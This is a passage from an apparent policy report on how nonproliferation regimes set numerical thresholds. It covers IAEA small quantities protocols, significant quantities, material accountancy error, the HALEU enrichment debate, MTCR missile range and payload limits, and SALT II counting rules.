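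The IAEA had pressed Saudi Arabia for years to change its safeguards arrangements, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*. In September 2023 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, told the agency's General Conference that the country had decided to rescind the protocol. World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia reiterates plans for nuclear energy* quotes him as saying that officials were still arranging for full safeguards. Saudi Arabia formally requested the change in July 2024. That September the minister told the next General Conference that it should take effect by the end of December, according to the American broadcaster VOA. An exchange of letters ended the protocol on 31 December 2024, as the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2024) confirms.

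The process took about 15 months from the announcement. Saudi Arabia gave up the exemption voluntarily before starting its first reactor, so the rule that would have ended it automatically once a reactor was fuelled never applied. Waiting would have saved the country some paperwork and inspections for a while, but it would also have made a government with large nuclear plans look as if it had something to hide, which is a problem for a country that wants to buy reactors.

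Full safeguards give inspectors regular access to the nuclear material that Saudi Arabia declares. They are weaker against a state that hides a second programme, as Iraq did before 1991, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress.

### How the four rules compare

| Rule | Can a state change class? | Is the change automatic? | What the class brings | What a state has reason to do |
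|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTBT, Annex 2 | No | No; the list is fixed | A veto over entry into force | Withhold ratification, or bargain over it |
| IAEA Board, "most advanced" seats | Yes, every year | No; the outgoing Board decides | A vote, and for NPT parties a veto over NPT amendments | Argue for a favourable measure; keep the wording vague once in |
| CWC Council, industry seats | Yes, at the end of a two-year term | No; the region proposes and all parties vote | A vote | Win over other governments |
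| Small quantities protocol | Yes, at any time | Yes on paper; in practice the state usually has to report it | Relief from most reports and inspections | Stay under the limits, delay fuelling a reactor or understate what it has |

Each of the three rules that give a state a veto or a vote either leaves someone with discretion or never changes. This is probably because governments will accept a formula that decides how often inspectors visit them more readily than one that could deprive them of a seat.

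The rewards also affect what governments say about themselves. A government that wants a "most advanced" seat has reason to exaggerate its nuclear industry, and the Board can ask it for evidence, much as Egypt suggested. Asking for evidence helps less when a government has reason to understate its material to keep its exemption, because it can't prove that it has no undeclared plutonium, and inspectors would have to search for it. The 2005 text makes their job easier by ending the exemption when a state decides to build a facility. A government can hide that decision for a while, but a reactor takes years to build and is much harder to conceal than a kilogram of plutonium.

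## Setting a quantity of material: the IAEA significant quantity

When a state has too much nuclear material for a small quantities protocol, the IAEA uses the significant quantity (SQ) to judge how much missing material would matter. An SQ is the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. It includes an allowance for material lost in processing, so it differs from a critical mass, the minimum needed for an explosive chain reaction.

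### What counts as one SQ

The IAEA (2022) gives the current values in its safeguards glossary.

| Material | One SQ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium | Direct use |
| Uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium | 8 kg of uranium-233 | Direct use |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Direct use |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium | Indirect use |
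| Thorium | 20 t of thorium | Indirect use |

Direct-use material could go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Indirect-use material needs one or the other first, so its SQs are larger. For enriched uranium, the IAEA counts only the uranium-235.

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) is a useful short explanation of the term, but its reprint of the glossary's table lists uranium-233 instead of uranium-235 in both enriched-uranium rows. It is safer to copy the values from the glossary itself.

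The table gives no SQ for neptunium or americium, two elements that form in reactors and might also be usable in an explosive. The IAEA's Statute does not class them as nuclear material, but the agency collects information on separated stocks of them under a different monitoring scheme.

### Where the numbers came from

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, sets the aim of "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but defines neither phrase. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) recounts how the agency asked an advisory group of safeguards experts to define them. In 1977, after several years' work, the group proposed figures for how much missing material inspectors should be able to detect, how quickly, with what probability, and how often they could tolerate a false alarm. It called the figures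 provisional guidelines for planning and judging inspections. The agency accepted them as guidelines, not requirements, and they are still provisional almost fifty years later.

The direct-use quantities are older still. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, a paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, Cochran and Paine (1995) trace them to a 1967 United Nations document. According to Cochran, officials usually spoke of 5 or 6 kg of plutonium as the minimum for a simple first bomb, and the IAEA added an allowance for material lost while making it.

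In an earlier text that the two quote, the IAEA acknowledged that states with nuclear weapons could manage with less, but treated those as special cases that "need not be considered here". An IAEA official wrote in 1992 that the values relate to a non-nuclear-weapon state's first explosive. The 8 kg was therefore an estimate for a state with no experience of building nuclear weapons, not the least that anyone could use.

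### How quantity and time set the inspection schedule

To decide how often inspectors should visit, the IAEA also estimates a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into metal weapon components. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its methods and finished the rest of the weapon. The detection goals below are from the 2001 edition of the glossary, as reproduced by Cochran.

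| Diverted material | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20%, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

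At a store of fresh plutonium fuel, inspectors aim to check about once a month that no one has removed one SQ (8 kg) all at once. They also use the full stocktaking, usually yearly, to check for protracted diversion, the gradual removal of that amount.

The monthly goal is hard to reconcile with the first two rows of the table. A state that can convert plutonium metal in 10 days could finish well before a monthly inspection detected it. Cochran called this puzzling and added that even 10 days' warning would be too short for diplomacy to work. He also reported that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

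The IAEA can take longer to detect a diversion than these goals specify in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The SQ of plutonium remains 8 kg in every state. This seems sensible, because a government's record affects the risk that it has a hidden plant to process plutonium but not the amount of plutonium in a bomb.

The SQ also affects how much work inspectors do on each visit. Suppose a store holds 100 identical cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of catching a diversion of one SQ. A diverter would have to empty at least four cans. The IAEA has a basic formula for the number of items to check:

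n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of cans, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of cans that the diverter must empty. The result is 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), which rounds up to 44 cans. If the SQ were 4 kg, D would fall to 2 and the inspectors would have to check 69 cans. At 1 kg, they would have to check 90 of the 100.

### A worked case: Iran's 60 per cent uranium

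EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the IAEA's estimate of Iran's most highly enriched stock as 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. Iran had enriched this uranium to as much as 60 per cent, so the conversion is:

- 440.9 kg × 0.6 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235
- 264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = about 10.6 SQs

This means that the stock was 10.6 times the amount whose loss the IAEA always tries to detect, not that it could make 10.6 bombs. The same 264.5 kg of uranium-235 in fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent would come to only 3.5 SQs, because the divisor would be 75 kg.

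The count also covers the stock only as of June 2025. Israel, joined by the United States, began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. Nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In its report of 1 September 2026, the IAEA said it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location.

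Inspectors have recently had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, where they spent 12 to 15 September. Its Russian fuel is enriched to 4.5 per cent, so it is the least worrying of the uranium at issue. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says it cannot discuss resuming inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. Iran says it remains committed to meeting its safeguards obligations once conditions permit.

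Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it in June 2025, and the first visit was due on the day the strikes began. The agency told its members on 13 November 2026 that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

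By the date of that report, 17 months had passed since the last estimate, while the detection goal for fresh highly enriched uranium is one month. The criterion has stopped working because inspectors cannot reach the material, not because anyone disputes what 25 kg means or how to do the division.

### When measurement error is larger than the SQ

Iran is an extreme case, but material can be hard to account for even when a plant's owners cooperate fully. At a normal reactor, inspectors can count fuel assemblies, and any discrepancy means that something is wrong. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, so the operator has to estimate by measurement how much material is in the tanks and pipes.

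At each stocktaking, the operator works out the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant's measured inventory almost never matches its records exactly, though it would with perfect instruments and no theft. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 per cent when a plutonium reprocessing plant balances its material accounts, a standard from the 1970s that it still publishes. It expects 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant and 25 per cent at a waste store.

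Take a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. One per cent of that is 80 kg, so one standard deviation of the error equals ten SQs. The alarm has to be set high enough that ordinary error rarely triggers it. The Office of Technology Assessment shows the arithmetic:

- To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the inspectors raise the alarm only when the missing amount exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, here 132 kg.
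- To have a 95 per cent chance of setting off that alarm, a real loss must be twice as large, at 3.29 standard deviations. Here that is 263 kg, or about 33 SQs.

A loss of exactly one SQ would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than if nothing were missing. The yearly accounts of such a plant therefore provide almost no evidence of whether 8 kg is missing.

The figures are close to those of a real plant. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the smallest reliably detectable loss at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant would be 246 kg a year.

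Inspectors could accept more false alarms by halving the alarm level to 66 kg. They would then have a 79 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 132 kg, but 21 per cent of stocktakings with no loss would also trigger an alarm. Each alarm needs investigating, and inspectors who see many false ones may stop taking them seriously. A loss of 132 kg is also still more than 16 SQs.

Closing the books more often helps more. If they were closed weekly, the plant would handle about 154 kg between closings, 1 per cent of which is 1.5 kg, so the reliably detectable loss would fall to about 5 kg. That is less than one SQ, at least for a sudden removal. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week. Operators can instead estimate what is in the pipes while the plant runs, a method called near-real-time accountancy, though these estimates have their own errors.

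Lyman collects cases that make the problem look worse in practice than on paper:

- At a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, the unaccounted-for amount had grown to about 69 kg by 1994, apparently because powder stuck to the equipment. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing it, and by late 1996 had the figure below 10 kg.
- At the reprocessing plant on the same site, Japan admitted in 2003 to a cumulative gap of 206 kg between the plutonium it thought it had sent there and the plutonium it had measured. It later explained all but 59 kg.
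- At Britain's Thorp plant, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 SQs, and for eight months nobody noticed. Four years earlier the operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational.

None of these was a theft, as far as anyone knows. The plutonium at Thorp had leaked onto the floor of a sealed cell. But a system that failed to detect the loss of 24 SQs for eight months after an accident cannot be relied on to detect the loss of one SQ within a month when somebody is hiding it.

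For some years the IAEA dealt with the gap by using a second, looser goal based on what instruments at a given plant could detect. By 1991 it had dropped the term for this goal from its inspection criteria. Lyman suspects that the change hid an embarrassment, though others took it as a sign of stricter standards. Besides accounting, safeguards include cameras, seals and checks on a plant's design, which make some kinds of diversion much harder. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that judging safeguards by measurement precision alone underrates them, though it found that nobody could say by how much.

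### Is 8 kg too much?

In August 1994 Cochran and Paine asked the IAEA to cut its direct-use values roughly eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium or uranium-233 and 3 kg of uranium-235. They argued mainly that 8 kg overstates what a competent state needs. Safeguards apply to technically advanced countries such as Japan and Germany as well as to beginners, and much of the relevant knowledge was already public. They also objected to the allowance for losses, because a weapon maker can recover much of what it loses. They wanted a threshold below the amount needed for one weapon because a state could take a little material from each of several plants.

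The IAEA made little attempt to defend the number on physical grounds. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, and that the member states set them. He said that the $68 million a year it then spent on inspections could easily double. In a more guarded formal reply, the agency said that repeated reviews of the mass needed, the type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards had not shown enough reason for a change. It added that detection is a continuum, so inspectors have some chance of noticing a loss of any size.

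Outside experts disagreed about whether to lower the plutonium figure. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government, thought it should be 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake", because it was not clear that terrorists could match expert designers. A manager at a nuclear fuel company said the real aim of lowering the figure was to shut down reprocessing.

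The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore attributes the difference from the IAEA's figure to the adversary each body has in mind. Cochran and Paine report that in 1995 the US rules on guarding material used an even lower threshold, with the strictest protection starting at 2 kg for plutonium in its most readily usable forms. A threshold well below the amount needed for one bomb makes sense for guarding material because a thief may steal from several sites.

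Moore also gives the usual objection to a change, which is that halving the SQ to 4 kg would require an agency already short of money to inspect about twice as often. That estimate is reasonable as an order of magnitude, but it does not follow directly from the published goals, because they depend on conversion time, which would not halve with the SQ. In the store of 100 cans, halving the SQ raised the number of cans to check by 57 per cent. Some of the extra cost would come from small sites that now hold less than one SQ and would need more attention.

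The critics have the stronger argument about the wording of the definition. If some states could make a weapon with 4 kg, the possibility "cannot be excluded" at that amount, and the SQ should be lower under the IAEA's own definition. The agency has a better case when it treats the SQ as a planning figure. A lower value would not help at a plant whose yearly accounts have an error of 80 kg, because those accounts cannot reveal a loss of 8 kg, let alone 1 kg. It would make the most difference at stores and laboratories, where inspectors can count and weigh separate items. A drafter could get much of the benefit by lowering the figure only for those places, but the IAEA would then have to explain why it applies the loosest standard to the largest plants.

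### The 20 per cent line

The boundary between low and highly enriched uranium has a larger effect than any single value in the table. One SQ is 125 kg of uranium at 20 per cent enrichment but 380 kg at 19.75 per cent, and the detection goal for fresh material lengthens from one month to one year. A quarter of a percentage point of enrichment makes very little physical difference, so a reactor designer who wants rich fuel has good reason to stay just below 20 per cent.

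This mattered less when few reactors used such fuel. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to below 5 per cent. Many designs for small modular reactors, which are meant to be cheaper and quicker to build, need fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent. The industry calls this fuel high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU.

In June 2024 five researchers, including Garwin and Lyman, argued in *Science* that HALEU could be used directly in a weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) summarises their case and describes the opposite view as a widely held assumption. If the researchers are right, the upper part of the low-enriched range should be classified as direct-use material.

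Lyman (2025) returned to the point in *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel*, using nearly 50-year-old comments by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on a State Department cable about high-assay low-enriched uranium and IAEA safeguards. He thinks the document partly explains the system's "murky origins", and he wants an international review of the reactors that would use the fuel.

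The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, disputes this. In its *Open letter to Science*, it accepted that the risks need continual study but challenged the article after a technical review. Its press statement says that making a working explosive from HALEU would be highly complex, and impossible with some types of fuel. The society also objected that the researchers had named their preferred limit, 10 to 12 per cent, before the review they were asking for had begun.

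The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) noted that both sides wanted it to assess the risk. In January 2025 its head, Jill Hruby, said it was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a report by IPFM, an independent group of experts on nuclear materials. Hruby listed reactor type, enrichment, quantity and the form of the fuel as important factors, so a threshold based on enrichment alone leaves out the other three.

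The IAEA has another measure that does not jump at 20 per cent enrichment. For uranium enriched above 1 per cent, the number of "effective kilograms" is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of uranium at 19.75 per cent is 39 effective kilograms, and a tonne at 20 per cent is 40. In significant quantities, the same two tonnes are 2.6 and 8. The agency uses effective kilograms to decide, for example, whether a site counts as a nuclear facility. A sliding scale is harder to explain to ministers than a threshold at 20 per cent, but it gives nobody a reason to keep enrichment just below 20 per cent.

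### Why the quantities have lasted

The plutonium and uranium values have lasted for decades, mainly because physics roughly fixes how much material a nuclear explosive needs. Skill can reduce the amount only within limits, and the figures argued for publicly all fall between 1 kg and 8 kg of plutonium. A threshold in computing power has no similar physical basis, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for an AI model of a given ability.

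Cochran and Paine, who are critics of the SQ, say that American designers knew how to use much less than 8 kg by the early 1950s. If so, the SQ was already too high for an expert state when the IAEA adopted it, and it is too high by about the same amount now. Governments can allow for a constant error more easily than a changing one, because they can know its size.

The time goals depend much more on technology. In 2005 Cochran argued that a year was too long for low-enriched uranium, because a state could hide a small plant of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and do the remaining work in weeks or months. His objection is harder to dismiss today than any complaint about the 8 kg, because Isfahan has an enrichment plant that the IAEA cannot locate.

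## Setting a performance limit: missile range, payload and tests

An inspector can weigh plutonium, but a missile's range depends on its payload, fuel and trajectory, so a limit on performance needs rules for measuring it. The MTCR's founders chose a payload of 500 kg and a range of 300 km, and its members have since added rules for interpreting both figures. American and Soviet negotiators instead used what each type of missile had done in tests for their treaties on strategic weapons.

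### How the regime arrived at 500 kg and 300 km

The American government started with a definition in words. A 1982 presidential directive, held by the Reagan Library, covered any unmanned vehicle that was equipped to deliver a nuclear warhead or could reasonably be modified to carry one "a significant distance", meaning beyond an immediate tactical area. An official deciding on an export licence could have argued that many rockets met this definition or that they didn't.

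Richard Speier joined the Pentagon that year to start its non-proliferation office and then worked on the regime for ten years. Speier (1995), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, gives a first-hand account of the negotiations and says the American effort to get the other six governments to agree began in late 1982. Speier (1997), in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing*, told senators that 500 kg is the weight of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear warhead, and that 300 km is the strategic distance in the most compact theatres where a state might use nuclear-armed missiles. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, says these theatres were mainly in the Middle East.

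According to *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994), the Canadian government said that 300 km matched the distances in most of the likely theatres and was also a convenient, workable and achievable figure for export controls. The practical reason was probably as important as the geographic one, because seven governments had to accept the same number.

Neither figure marks a sharp boundary. Pyongyang is about 195 km from Seoul, and Damascus about 210 km from Tel Aviv, so a missile with a range well below the limit could cover either distance. The payload figure has the same weakness as the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, because both are based on an inexperienced weapon designer. The W76 warhead on American Trident submarines is usually estimated to weigh around 100 kg. A state able to build a warhead that light could deliver it with a missile whose payload is under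 the 500 kg limit, though by then it could probably build its own missiles.

Space rockets were harder to agree on than the range and payload limits. Bowen reports that the United States needed some 18 months to persuade all its partners to control them as strictly as ballistic missiles. Such controls threatened joint space ventures and relations with developing countries. According to Speier's *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*, all seven governments eventually "yielded to the laws of physics", because space rockets and ballistic missiles use interchangeable hardware, technology and factories. The guidelines published in the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987) contain a promise not to impede national space programmes as long as these could not contribute to delivering nuclear weapons. That promise offers very little to a programme building rockets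 big enough to put a satellite in orbit, because the same technology could be used in missiles.

The founders deliberately left out manned aircraft, although an ordinary fighter-bomber easily carries 500 kg for 300 km. Bowen quotes an American official who said at the 1987 announcement that missiles offered more speed and surprise. The official also saw no feasible way to impose comparable controls on an aircraft trade worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

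### Category I, Category II and the "strong presumption"

Category I covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that meet both the range and payload thresholds, and their main subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines, re-entry vehicles and guidance sets. Some subsystems have their own limits. In the July 1994 annex to the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993), a rocket engine belongs in Category I if its total impulse, roughly its thrust multiplied by its burning time, is at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. A guidance set belongs there if it can land half its shots within a distance of the target equal to 3.33 per cent of the range, or 10 km at a range of 300 km. A conventional warhead that misses by 10 km is nearly useless, so the drafters were evidently thinking of a nuclear weapon aimed at a city.

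A system that contains a Category I item is also Category I, unless nobody could separate, remove or copy the item. Without this rule, an exporter could hide a controlled engine inside an uncontrolled rocket.

Category II covers the rest of the annex: propellants, structural materials, flight instruments, test equipment and, since the early 1990s, some complete missiles. Most of these items have other uses, and governments decide on their export case by case.

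The guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, which is less than a ban. A government may approve a sale on rare occasions if it obtains binding undertakings from the buyer's government and itself takes responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only as stated. The guidelines ban outright only the export of factories for Category I items. Speier told the senators that it made no sense for a non-proliferation regime to create new suppliers.

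The numerical limits gave diplomats a definite demand to make. In *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, Spector (2018) credits diplomacy built around these limits with helping in 1990 to end the Condor II, a joint missile project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. He also lists South Africa's abandoned missile and space-launcher programmes and Libya's 2003 agreement to give up its Category I missiles. In virtually every case, he writes, outside events also helped, such as changes of leadership and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

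The Condor II also shows that a clear threshold does little without enforcement. Its planned range of 800 to 1,000 km was well above the limit, but Bowen describes how West European firms kept supplying it, some of them from countries that had just helped found the regime.

### Trading payload for range

A limit on range alone would treat a rocket that carries a small camera 300 km the same as one that carries a bomb that far, and a limit on payload alone would cover heavy battlefield rockets that fly only 30 km. Using both limits avoids these mistakes, but a rocket's owner can still reduce its payload to increase its range, or the reverse.

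Take an invented single-stage rocket that weighs 1,000 kg empty, holds 4,000 kg of propellant and expels its exhaust at 2,300 metres per second. The rocket equation gives the speed it gains:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here v is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass at lift-off and m₁ is the mass after the propellant has burned. With a 1,000 kg payload, m₀ is 6,000 kg and m₁ is 2,000 kg, so the rocket gains 2,300 × ln 3, or 2,527 m/s. If gravity and air resistance take away 850 m/s during the climb, 1,677 m/s remains. For a short flight at the best angle, the range is roughly the square of the speed divided by the acceleration of gravity, so the range here is about 1,677² ÷ 9.81 m, or 287 km.

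| Payload | m₀ / m₁ | Speed after losses | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 3.00 | 1,677 m/s | 287 km |
| 950 kg | 3.05 | 1,716 m/s | 300 km |
| 500 kg | 3.67 | 2,138 m/s | 466 km |
| 250 kg | 4.20 | 2,451 m/s | 612 km |

The figures are approximate because the calculation ignores the curve of the Earth and keeps the losses constant. With its full load, the rocket has a range of 287 km, which is 13 km below the limit, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure. Removing 50 kg of payload increases the range to 300 km. Halving the payload adds 63 per cent to the full-load range without any change to the engine or tanks.

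The introduction to the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) requires a government reviewing an export to take account of the ability to trade off range and payload. The clause goes back at least to the 1994 edition. In effect, a missile falls into Category I if it can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km under any loading. The invented rocket meets this test because it carries 500 kg for 466 km. A rocket that can carry 500 kg only 280 km does not, because it would have to carry less than 500 kg to reach 300 km.

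Range can also be traded for payload. MTCR (2017), a handbook for export officials, gives the example of a space rocket that its maker specifies for satellites of less than 500 kg. The same rocket might carry more than 500 kg further than 300 km, which would put it in Category I.

The rule explains why Speier lists the Soviet Scud as a Category I missile while Bowen gives the Scud-B a range of 280 km. The standard Scud-B carries a warhead of about a tonne, which could be made much lighter to extend the missile's range. Iraq roughly doubled the range of its Scuds by lightening the warhead and adding propellant, and fired the modified missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991.

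The 1994 annex did not define range or payload, so exporters could choose a method of measurement that favoured them. The 2024 edition defines both. Range is the distance a system can travel with full tanks in still air, on the flight path that takes it furthest. For a drone, it is the one-way distance regardless of the limits of its radio link, so a maker can't get under 300 km by allowing for the return flight. Payload is everything aboard that does not keep the vehicle flying. If a missile's re-entry vehicle separates, the payload includes that vehicle, its guidance and any decoys as well as the explosive.

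A payload limit based on weight also does not account for the warhead's shape. An analysis published by the Nautilus Institute examined whether an American naval interceptor, a missile built to shoot down other missiles, could carry a 500 kg nuclear warhead. It estimated that an implosion warhead of that weight would be 58 to 76 cm in diameter, compared with about 40 cm for the missile. The wider warhead would make the missile less stable in flight, but the analysis concluded that this would not stop a determined owner from fitting one.

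A drafter could set limits at more than one point on the range-payload curve. In 2012 the United States and South Korea revised a bilateral understanding on South Korean missiles to allow a range of 800 km with a 500 kg payload, and heavier payloads at shorter ranges. This suited two allies who knew the missiles well, but an export official applying such a rule would need a reliable performance curve for every rocket on the market.

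### Missiles advertised just under the limit

China developed the M-11 for export in the 1980s with a stated range of 280 km. It reportedly carried a payload of about 800 kg, so with a lighter load it would have exceeded the 300 km limit, and the United States treated it as Category I. In October 1994 China agreed in a joint statement with the United States not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km. China thereby accepted the American position that a missile should be judged by what it could do rather than by its stated specification.

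The Iskander-E, the export model of a missile the Russian army uses, has an advertised range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just under both limits. Most estimates put the range of the army's version at up to 500 km. Selling a weaker model is a legitimate way to meet a performance limit, as long as the buyer cannot easily undo the change.

The BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India and Russia developed together, had an advertised range of 290 km. Its warhead weighs only 200 to 300 kg, so a somewhat longer range would not have put it in Category I. At 300 km, however, it would have entered Category II as a complete missile, and Russia had belonged to the regime since 1995, while India was outside it. By the usual accounts, the missile reaches 290 km only if it cruises high for most of the flight, and it flies little more than 100 km if it skims the sea throughout.

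India joined the MTCR in June 2016. That October, India and Russia agreed to extend the range of their BrahMos missile, and in March 2017 India tested a version with a reported range of more than 400 km. The test came less than nine months after India joined, which suggests that the earlier 290 km range was due more to the MTCR rule than to engineering limits. India has since worked on a version with a reported range of 800 km, while the batteries it agreed to sell to the Philippines in 2022 use the 290 km model.

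India's status had changed, but the missile was no less dangerous than before. Speier writes that the founders did not intend the regime to increase transfers of missile technology, even among members. In practice, joining made cooperation easier, and Spector notes that India could join without giving up its Category I missiles, which the United States had required of some earlier applicants.

### The test of intended use

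After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for a variety of missiles. This undermined the reasoning behind the 500 kg payload threshold. A chemical warhead with 50 kg of nerve agent is a smaller version of one with 500 kg, so no payload threshold separates the missiles that could carry such warheads from all the others.

The partners could have lowered both the range and payload limits, but Britain, for one, was reluctant. A minister told Parliament that there were no plans to do so (Hansard, 1990). A year later another minister explained that the parameters were meant for nuclear delivery systems and that Britain would have to look carefully at any change (Hansard, 1991). Ozga points out that members regularly sold smaller missile systems to non-members. Speier's essay adds the strategic reason that anti-tank and air-defence missiles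 often help a weaker state hold off an attacker.

The partners kept the range and payload limits and added a purpose criterion. Under the guidelines of 7 January 1993, the strong presumption of denial also applies to any missile, even a small one outside the annex, and to every other item in the annex, if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends it for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The 1993 text also added the words "regardless of their purpose" to the 1987 rule for Category I, so a large missile stays in that category even if its purpose is acceptable.

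Item 19, the Category II entry for missiles with a range of 300 km, dates from the same round of changes. A later addition covers certain drones of any range that have a tank of more than 20 litres for spraying aerosols. Both are again capability criteria, but the first has no payload figure and the second replaces it with a tank volume, which suits a different weapon.

The intent test is much harder to apply than the numerical limits. The exporting government must base its judgement on "all available, persuasive information", and another partner may find the same information unpersuasive. Ozga judged in 1994 that the change had "in theory" tightened the controls substantially.

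Speier's testimony gives an example of how an official might infer intent. Israel had reported that Russia was helping Iran to build missiles with a range of about 2,000 km, and Speier argued that the missiles were too inaccurate to be effective without a weapon of mass destruction. The inference is reasonable, but it works best for large, inaccurate missiles, which Category I already covers. An accurate rocket with a range of 150 km has many ordinary military uses, so an official would need intelligence about the buyer to infer intent.

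The purpose criterion also does not prevent false positives. Large surveillance drones meet both the range and payload thresholds, and an American official complained in a speech (New Paradigms Forum, *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*) that the benchmark "has not held up well" for such drones.

### Counting what a missile type has done in tests

MTCR partners can leave a missile's "inherent" capability to judgement because each decides on its own exports. Two rivals limiting their own arsenals need a criterion that both can observe. Speier argues that parties to a treaty also assume it permits whatever it does not prohibit, so its rules have to be clear enough to enforce.

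The number of warheads on a missile was the hardest thing to observe in the 1970s. The superpowers had begun to fit missiles with several warheads, known as MIRVs, that could each hit a different target. A satellite could photograph a silo but not the inside of the missile's nose cone. Flight tests were easier to observe because radars could track the separate re-entry vehicles as they came down.

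The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, limited each side to 1,200 launchers for ballistic missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). If a side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the side had also tested it with a single warhead. Such an attribution rule presumes that every item of a type has the capability that one item has shown. The treaty also barred the parties from encrypting radio data from tests where this would impede verification. It never entered into force, but both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986.

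The rule was designed to overcount. The Soviet Union had single-warhead versions of its SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 missiles, and all of them counted as MIRVed. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, silos for an older single-warhead missile stood among similar silos for the SS-19, and Moscow eventually agreed to count them all as MIRVed. Counting ambiguous cases this way gave the Soviet Union a reason to make future systems visibly different.

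SALT II undercounted in another way, because its main limits applied to launchers, not warheads. An American Minuteman III with three warheads and a Soviet SS-18 with ten each counted as one. The treaty also left out the Soviet Backfire bomber, whose range the two sides disputed. President Brezhnev instead gave a written assurance that the Soviet Union would not enable the bomber to reach targets across an ocean.

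A rule based on tests works as long as a military will not rely on a capability it has never tested. That assumption is fairly safe for MIRVs, which have to release several warheads in sequence on precise courses, but less safe when a state can choose how to run the test.

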